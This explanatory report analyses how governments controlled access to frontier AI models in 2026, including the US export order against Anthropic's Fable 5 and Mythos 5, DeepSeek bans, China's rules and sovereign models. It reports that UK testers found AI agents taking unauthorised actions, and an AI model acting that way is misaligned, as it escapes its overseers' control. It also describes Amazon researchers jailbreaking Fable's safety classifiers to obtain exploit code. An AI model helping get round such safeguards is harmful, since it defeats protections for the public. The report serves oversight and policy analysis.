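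Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption. Many reports said Washington had told him there was "zero chance", but the phrase came from an unnamed source who spoke to The Telegraph. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported more cautiously that the White House was "poised to reject" the request. American officials indicated that they would probably lift the controls for everyone or for nobody, and they lifted them on 30 June.

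The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory" and began to assess their effects, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). It then opened talks with the White House about access to the models, because Anthropic could no longer grant it. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been discussing Mythos with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, days before the order. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, after Anthropic had released its successor.

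European politicians who rarely agree called for AI sovereignty, including the French centrist Gabriel Attal, who compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and the nationalists Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders. Aura Salla, a Member of the European Parliament, disagreed. She thought Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were inadequate. The AI Frontiers commentary *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues, however, that Europe's cyber defenders cannot do without such models.

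Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the case for national control a week before the cut-off. On 4 June he launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy and warned that foreign AI platforms could be used against Canadians, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026). The strategy treats AI as critical infrastructure on a par with energy and defence, according to E&E News' *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race*. After the cut-off, Carney said that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but that Canadians would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify" (Fortune, 2026). He also compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, because many institutions that seem independent can fail together if they all rely on one model.

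The practical harm was probably small. The controls were brief, Anthropic's older models kept working, and AI Frontiers rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, about as capable as Fable. But the allies were alarmed that the United States had given them no notice or exemption. The French council had a smaller precedent in the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. Those sanctions targeted particular officials of the court, while the June order covered every foreigner, whatever their government's relations with the United States.

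### Keeping DeepSeek off government devices

Governments first became alarmed about a foreign chatbot in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and a free app that was soon among the most downloaded in the world. The app stored users' data on servers in China, where the law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. Within about three weeks, authorities in at least four places had restricted the app.

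| | First action in 2025 | Legal basis | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | EU data protection law, enforced by the national privacy regulator | DeepSeek's handling of data about anyone in Italy |
| Taiwan | 31 January | Government rules on products that endanger national cybersecurity | Agencies, public schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure |
| Australia | 4 February | A direction from the head of the Home Affairs department under the government's protective security policy | DeepSeek's apps, products and web services on federal systems and devices |
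| South Korea | Early February | Ministries' own security rules, then privacy law | Work computers at several ministries, then new downloads of the app nationwide |

Italy's regulator asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it kept them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, which affected private citizens as well as civil servants. Australia only required officials to remove DeepSeek from their work phones, and private citizens could go on using it.

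A ban's legal basis affects how it can end. South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent. DeepSeek accepted a suspension of new downloads in mid-February, changed its privacy terms, and returned to the app stores on 28 April. DeepSeek can't end a security ban like Australia's this way, because better privacy terms don't reduce the Chinese government's power over the company.

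These measures were aimed mostly at DeepSeek's own service. Anyone could still download the weights of R1 and run them on a computer in Canberra or Seoul, which keeps the data in the country but doesn't change the model's answers. CAISI, the American testing office, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. It also found that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI belongs to a government that wants other countries to buy American models, so those countries might want to repeat the tests. But the findings concern the weights themselves, so officials who check only where the servers are would miss these problems.

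These governments lost very little by excluding DeepSeek, because their staff could use American models instead. A government that also stopped trusting American suppliers would have far fewer alternatives.

### How China approves a chatbot

China requires public AI services made by its own companies to go through an approval process with roughly five steps. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so the process mainly determines what Chinese models may output to Chinese users.

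1. The provider establishes whether it needs approval. The duty applies to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, as Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) of the law firm Han Kun explain for the related rules on algorithms. A tool that a company uses only internally is exempt.
2. A provider that merely calls somebody else's approved model through a programming interface registers with its local internet regulator. A provider with its own model needs a national filing, which takes more work.
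3. For a national filing, the provider tests the model against a technical standard. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
4. The provider gives the results, its question banks and its lists of blocked keywords to the provincial regulator. Officials there try the model themselves before they pass the file to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national regulator.
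5. The national regulator publishes the approval with a filing number. The provider must show the model's name and the number prominently in its product.

The standard also requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden ones, but no more than 5% of those on another list, which covers China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects. A chatbot therefore has to give acceptable answers about politics, and a developer can't pass by training it to avoid the subject.

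The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026) counted 1,245 services with national filings and 955 applications registered locally as of 31 October 2026. Those totals were up from 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Officials approved 133 national filings in September and October, including three for services that run on a phone and one for a service designed to imitate a human personality.

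At that rate, approval is no longer rare, and critics who expect any such system to stifle an industry have to account for that. But the figures leave out the services that officials rejected, the months that others spent waiting, and the answers that developers trained their models not to give. Chinese developers at least know the pass marks, while American developers don't know the NSA's classified threshold. But a published standard can still be severe, and much of China's standard concerns opinions.

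### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government is also deciding which models may leave the country. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (2026) proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of controlled exports. The proposal would ban companies from exporting 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November.

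The forbidden group includes AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and models trained on what the draft calls the country's "core data". The licensed group is broader. Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article for a Chinese magazine, explains that the core technology of a large model would need a licence if it met any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the figure Biden had used for his reporting rule.
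- It has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is smaller, at 1.6 trillion, but ranks in the top ten. The controls would barely affect most of these models because technology that is already public is exempt. DeepSeek has published its model's weights, and Moonshot and Alibaba have published weights for versions of theirs. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption doesn't cover it.

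The controls also depend on how a foreign customer uses the model. A Brazilian ministry could use ERNIE through Baidu's website or programming interface without any licence, because the commerce ministry (2026) does not count that as exporting technology. If the Brazilian ministry wanted a copy on its own servers in Brasília, Baidu would need a licence. The draft thus restricts the option that would give the customer some control, while leaving it free to choose the one that makes it most dependent on China. Washington's June order, by contrast, cut foreigners off from the online service itself.

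The ministry promised near-automatic licences for publishing new open-source models and for Chinese companies that run models in their own clouds abroad. It also offered easier treatment for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes. Officials would still have to issue these licences, and could one day refuse. In July, Reuters had reported that the authorities were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and others about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A country that relies on Chinese models therefore can't be sure of getting new ones, though it can keep those it has already downloaded.

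The ministry said the controls were not aimed at any country and would help prevent misuse. Rong traces them partly to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore, and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials blocked the sale in April. Companies must now register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad or come under foreign ownership, although the catalogue is still a draft. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

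### Britain's reliance on access

The United Kingdom has no frontier model of its own. It has tried to make itself useful to the companies that do, chiefly through its AI Security Institute, which tests models before release under voluntary arrangements. The government founded the institute in 2023 to study dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control. In February 2025 it narrowed the institute's focus to security and, at the same time, signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). A similar agreement with OpenAI followed in July, so the government was seeking partnerships with the companies whose models it tested.

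The institute's testing has been good enough to produce findings that embarrass AI developers. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August its testers found agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions.

In September, however, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, according to a Financial Times report covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic gave no public reason, and British officials reportedly feared that American laboratories were turning protectionist. The government said that it still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release a week earlier.

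Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the missed model "just the start of what is to come", because he thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A single case does not prove such a policy. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said an institute that waits for companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and wanted testing made compulsory. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would work for a popular chatbot, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to approved partners, and a developer could avoid the requirement by excluding British partners.

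Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, hopes to get further by agreement. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. If the G20 countries agreed to independent checks, the institute would depend less on companies' goodwill. But the United States, as a member, would have to accept foreign examination of its most valuable models.

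Britain is also hedging, with a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund for domestic developers. During the June cut-off, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the central question for national defence was one of "our AI capability".

### Three publicly backed models

South Korea, India and Switzerland have each put public money or public computers into language models, with quite different aims.

| | Public support | Capability | Use by public bodies |
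|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About 530 billion won ($380 million) planned for a contest among national developers | LG's K-EXAONE ranked seventh among the world's open-weight models in January 2026 | The Bank of Korea runs an assistant on a model from Naver |
| India | For the start-up Sarvam, 4,096 Nvidia chips with a subsidy of about 990 million rupees ($11 million) | A 105-billion-parameter model, released in early 2026 and strongest in Indian languages | Sarvam's voice tools serve Aadhaar, the national identity system |
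| Switzerland | University researchers and time on Alps, a public supercomputer | Apertus, released in September 2025, roughly matches Meta's open models of 2024 | Early users were mostly researchers and businesses |

South Korea has the most ambitious programme. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, asked them to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, and planned to eliminate the weaker teams in stages. It dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, in January 2026 because Naver's entry contained a component that Alibaba had trained. In the same month the Bank of Korea introduced an assistant that runs a Naver model on its own closed network. The bank was presumably less concerned than the contest judges with who had trained every part of a model, and more concerned with keeping its interest rate deliberations inside the bank.

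India's best argument for national control is language. The Aadhaar authority signed up Sarvam in March 2025, before the company had built its large subsidised model, to provide spoken help and fraud warnings in ten languages. The system runs on the authority's own isolated machines. A model that understands spoken Odia may be more useful to the authority than one that excels at mathematics, and foreign developers have less reason to build it.

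The Swiss developers of Apertus wanted a model that anyone could inspect, so they published its training data and methods as well as its weights. An outsider can therefore check what went into its answers, which is impossible with Claude and only partly possible with DeepSeek. When Apertus appeared, it was about a year behind Meta's open models, which were not the best available.

All three countries trained their models on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. The US government has controlled exports of these chips before, and the Biden administration's plan for rationing them put much of the EU's east in a less favoured tier than other member states. Nobody can switch off Apertus now, but an American export rule could make a successor much harder to train.

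### Europe as a customer

The EU has so far found it easier to subsidise suppliers than to commit its own governments to buying from them. In early June 2026 the Commission announced measures to strengthen European chipmaking and cloud computing. The French council welcomed the supply measures but found the plans for demand much too modest. It wants a "European preference" in public procurement, under which public buyers would favour European suppliers, and rules that make it easier to switch suppliers.

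The Commission began testing such buying in October 2025, when it opened a tender of up to €180 million for cloud services for EU institutions. It scored the bids on eight aspects of sovereignty, including which country's courts had jurisdiction over the supplier and where its components came from. With this method, a buyer can accept some dependence for a better price or quality, which a simple nationality rule would not allow. An American company can also score better by offering its service through a European partner.

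A broader law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is supposed to expand Europe's data centres and set a common policy for how public administrations buy cloud services. AI Frontiers cites the law's repeated delays, and scaled-back plans for "gigafactories" of AI computing, as evidence that Europe moves too slowly. The French council points out that if the owners of new data centres rent most of the capacity to American companies, Europe will supply the land and electricity without gaining any control over the models.

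### Weaker and dearer

The obvious objection to all this spending is that it buys worse models for more money. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. No European subsidy will come close to that. A health service that insists on a national model might give its doctors worse help every working day to guard against a foreign shutdown, which has so far happened once and lasted less than three weeks.

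AI Frontiers concedes the point about money but replies, in part, that most work doesn't need the best model. Companies already choose cheaper Chinese models for ordinary tasks, and open-weight models are only months behind the leaders. A ministry could therefore use an American model every day and keep a weaker one on its own servers as a backup, much as a hospital keeps a diesel generator. This costs far less than building a frontier model, but it only works if staff practise switching over.

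The other part of the reply is about bargaining power. American developers are short of computing power, and by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent some. If the developers came to need European data centres and customers, Washington would hurt its own companies by cutting Europe off. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also supply machines and parts needed to make AI chips. AI Frontiers suggests that such countries pool their purchases, and cites the Eurofighter Typhoon, a jet that four European governments developed together, as an example to follow for larger projects.

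The Typhoon took around twenty years to reach air forces after the first agreements, so it is a discouraging example for a technology in which a model can be obsolete within a year. Bargaining power is also hard to use quickly. Britain couldn't get an exemption in June, even though it has the best-regarded testing institute outside the United States.

The spare model is the more convincing idea, but it works worst for cyber defence. A model that is six months behind can summarise a patient's notes well, but it may miss a software flaw that an attacker finds with a newer model. Washington could also withhold the best model from other countries in the emergency when a government most needs it. For cyber defence, a European government therefore still has to choose between paying for a frontier model it probably can't afford and negotiating access in advance. AI Frontiers thinks European leaders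 should have sought guaranteed early access before they found out in June how little notice they would get.

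## Can officials tell that a model is too dangerous to release?

Screening helps only if officials can recognise a dangerous model. If they can't, they will hold back harmless models and let some harmful ones through, even under a fairer procedure. In June 2026, American officials twice restricted models they judged dangerous. They forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launch, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before it launched. Both restrictions ended within three weeks. Officials have published very little of their evidence, so most of what outsiders know about the danger comes from the companies.

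### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme in early June.

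*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about Fable's launch several times and nobody objected. But officials already distrusted the company's list of partners. They had approved 111 organisations, many abroad, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

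Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

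The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no details, according to the source.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. He required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He gave no reason, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

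Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls and commit to a new way of assessing risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable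 came back online on 1 July.

### Two accounts of the danger

Fable and Mythos are the same model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking skills. Officials took Amazon's report as a sign that people would soon get around them, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. The White House adviser David Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, quoted by Rozenshtein, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

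Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had seen the technique reveal only a few simple vulnerabilities, all of them already known. Before launch, government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every smaller bypass. The British institute's results support this. In December 2025 it reported that every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). If one narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, every frontier model would have to be withdrawn from sale.

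Anthropic's explanation depends on its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look harmful. Anthropic sets them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets the user only the harmless material within that margin. A more serious one unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers found only a minor jailbreak, which gave them access to routine defensive work that Fable blocked as a precaution.

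Anthropic's best evidence comes from repeating the work on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other products.

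Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and its post doesn't give success rates or the instructions it used. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than the report's contents justified. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day.

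These tests weaken Sacks's description of a cyber weapon more than they weaken the officials' worry. The retests cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, so they can't rule out that a more patient attacker would have obtained something worse with a related technique. Anthropic answers that thousands of hours of expert attacks had not produced such a result, which is reassuring but doesn't show that later attacks would also fail.

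A jailbreak of Fable also doesn't explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5. Mythos's partners already had the version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new. The danger with Mythos was that a partner might misuse it or pass it on, which is presumably why the Korean firm's suspected ties to China worried the administration. Lutnick's 26 June letter mentioned "diversion risks", and he first restored Mythos to approved American organisations. Commerce probably used a single order to address two concerns, one about Fable's safeguards and the other about who was using Mythos. Anthropic's retests address only the concern about Fable.

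### What changed before the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, and that any answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Officials had reportedly told CAISI that month to stop publishing its findings, so outsiders have only the company's summary. If it is accurate, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that the government had treated as a reason for recall.

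When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable passes the user to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic's retests showed could find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier may therefore make little difference to someone trying to repeat Amazon's work. It could still help if the technique would have produced more harmful results with more effort.

The rest of the settlement was about procedure. Anthropic promised government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, computing power for government research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

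Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Applying its four criteria to Amazon's finding shows how the two sides could interpret the same report so differently.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that already exist. On Anthropic's evidence, the gain here was close to zero.
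- **Breadth** is the number of different attack tasks it works for. Anthropic says it unlocked one kind of behaviour.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. Anthropic called the bypass relatively simple, which would raise this score, though the flaws themselves were minor.
- **Discoverability** is how easily others could get hold of the technique. Simple techniques are easy to rediscover.

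A simple jailbreak that works quickly scores as serious on the last two criteria even if it adds no new capability. The draft doesn't yet specify how to combine the scores. If testers add them, such a jailbreak could count as serious overall. Multiplying them seems closer to what matters, because a capability gain of zero would make the overall score zero.

### Export rules and the is-informed letter

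Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations, through which Commerce controls goods, software and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. An exporter normally checks a public list to see whether it needs a licence. No entry on the list covered AI models in June 2026. A Biden administration rule had added model weights in January 2025, but Trump's officials dropped it a few months later.

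Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security can bypass the list by sending a company an is-informed letter, which tells it privately that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The bureau has sent such letters fairly often to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was broader, covering every foreign person in the world.

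It reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Foreign persons include engineers on work visas, but not American citizens or permanent residents. The rule therefore applied to some of Anthropic's researchers, including people the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

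Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first lets the bureau require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking skills give this concern some factual basis, but it knows of no earlier case in which the bureau applied this ground to foreigners of every nationality. The second lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

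In the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice steps that Congress attached to the emerging-technology power. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that is-informed letters don't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). That may be a sufficient answer for the military-intelligence ground, but it is less clearly sufficient for the emerging-technology ground.

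### Is a prompt an export?

Suppose a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle asks Fable to check some code. The engineer receives a few paragraphs of text, and the weights stay on a server. Giving the engineer the weights would almost certainly have been an export to Canada by Anthropic. It is much less clear whether sending the text is also an export, and the legality of the June order depends heavily on that question.

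The bureau's past practice favours Anthropic. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June. When the bureau revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to a technology is not a release of it, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts.

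Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone collects a huge number of a model's answers and trains a copy on them. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can be used to reproduce the model, selling answers gradually transfers the technology. The law review's objection is that people can also, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. Distillation also requires an enormous number of queries, so it would be a decent reason to cut off a Chinese laboratory with thousands of accounts but a poor reason to cut off the engineer in Seattle.

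Rozenshtein also suggests that attack code written by Fable might itself count as controlled technology, whoever receives it. But this theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, and Commerce would then have to show that Fable's filters were too weak to block them. Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves and mentioned no particular outputs.

Congress had already begun to address the gap. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill would let Commerce control a foreign person's use of an American item over a network if the secretary found that this could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Most of the debate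 was about Chinese companies renting American chips, though one supporter also mentioned tools for offensive cyber operations.

Anthropic's defenders can fairly argue that the House would not have voted to give Commerce a power it already had. But courts tend to give unfinished bills little weight, and lawmakers sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt. The House version would have given the June order a much stronger legal basis, although Commerce would still have had to show that a model is an item under the regulations. A narrower Senate version covers cloud infrastructure and users linked to a few countries such as China, according to Congress Docket. It probably wouldn't let Commerce stop a Canadian from using a finished chatbot.

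No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes. Commerce can still send another letter on the same theory.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch date. Two White House offices, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy, asked the company to restrict it. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

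On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI opened its three GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies. It had expected a staggered launch, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners", but went along because it thought cooperating was the quickest way to a full release.

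OpenAI said that Sol, the strongest of the three models, fell below "critical", the highest category of cyber risk in the company's own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The company added that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used", and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

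CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release all three models publicly on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official denied this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that the company decides when to release its models.

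Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable a week earlier. If OpenAI needed no permission, it could have ignored the request, but the request came less than two weeks after a competitor lost its best products overnight. OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in the sense that the government had not yet forced it to limit the release of its models. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in Trump's June order.

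### Did officials treat comparable models alike?

On the weekend of the recall, an official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official said any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. This is at least a standard that can be compared with the models on sale at the time.

| | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
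|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Similar to the earlier Mythos Preview in British government tests | Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model | Sol rivals Mythos Preview on one benchmark, according to OpenAI |
| Public access before the restriction | General | General for Fable, partners only for Mythos | None |
| Government action | No recall | Licence requirement, 12 to 30 June | Request for a limited launch, 26 June to 9 July |
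| Access meanwhile | General | Nobody, then over 100 approved organisations for Mythos | About 20 approved companies |

GPT-5.5 is the difficult case for the government. Anyone could use it, and Britain's AI Security Institute had found it roughly level with Mythos Preview, the model that started the alarm in April. If Mythos Preview was the standard for what is too dangerous, GPT-5.5 about met it. The security writer Bruce Schneier had pointed out the similarity a month before the recall, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026).

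Officials may have meant Mythos 5, which was newer and apparently stronger. In that case, they could consistently say that GPT-5.5 was below the threshold, that Fable contained a model above it but had a gap in its safeguards, and that GPT-5.6 was close enough to justify a delay. But nobody published the threshold or said which Mythos model it was based on, so a company could not have checked its own model in advance.

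The request to OpenAI makes it less likely that officials were simply punishing Anthropic after its fight with the Pentagon. Within two weeks, and for a similar reason, they also restricted a company they got on with. They still treated Anthropic more harshly. OpenAI negotiated for weeks before its launch and kept about 20 customers, while Anthropic says it had 90 minutes, and it lost all of its customers for both models. Part of the difference is that Fable was already public. Part may be that Anthropic refused a request that OpenAI accepted, though a company's willingness to cooperate is weak evidence of how dangerous its model is.

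### What a cyber benchmark can predict

The British institute's tests are the best public measurements of these models. They consist of 95 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or reverse-engineering a program, at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

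These scores can show a jump between generations. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both score well above the other two models, so officials who became more worried in the spring of 2026 had good reason to. The scores are much less useful for deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. A threshold of 70% would have restricted GPT-5.5 but allowed Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell.

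The order changes on the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, which Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for a model's true success rate is about 3% to 56% after two successes in ten attempts, and about 7% to 65% after three. Testers would need hundreds of attempts to tell apart two models whose true rates were 20% and 30%.

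The simulated network also had no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Success there shows that a model can carry out a long attack, but not that the attack would work against a bank whose staff notice strange logins. But attackers can get better results than the testers did by giving the model better tools or more time. Schneier cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well as Mythos with more help from its user, and OpenAI reports that its models' scores rise as they reason for longer. A threshold therefore has to specify how much help and computing power the testers provide, and a model that passes in June may be more dangerous by December even if its weights haven't changed.

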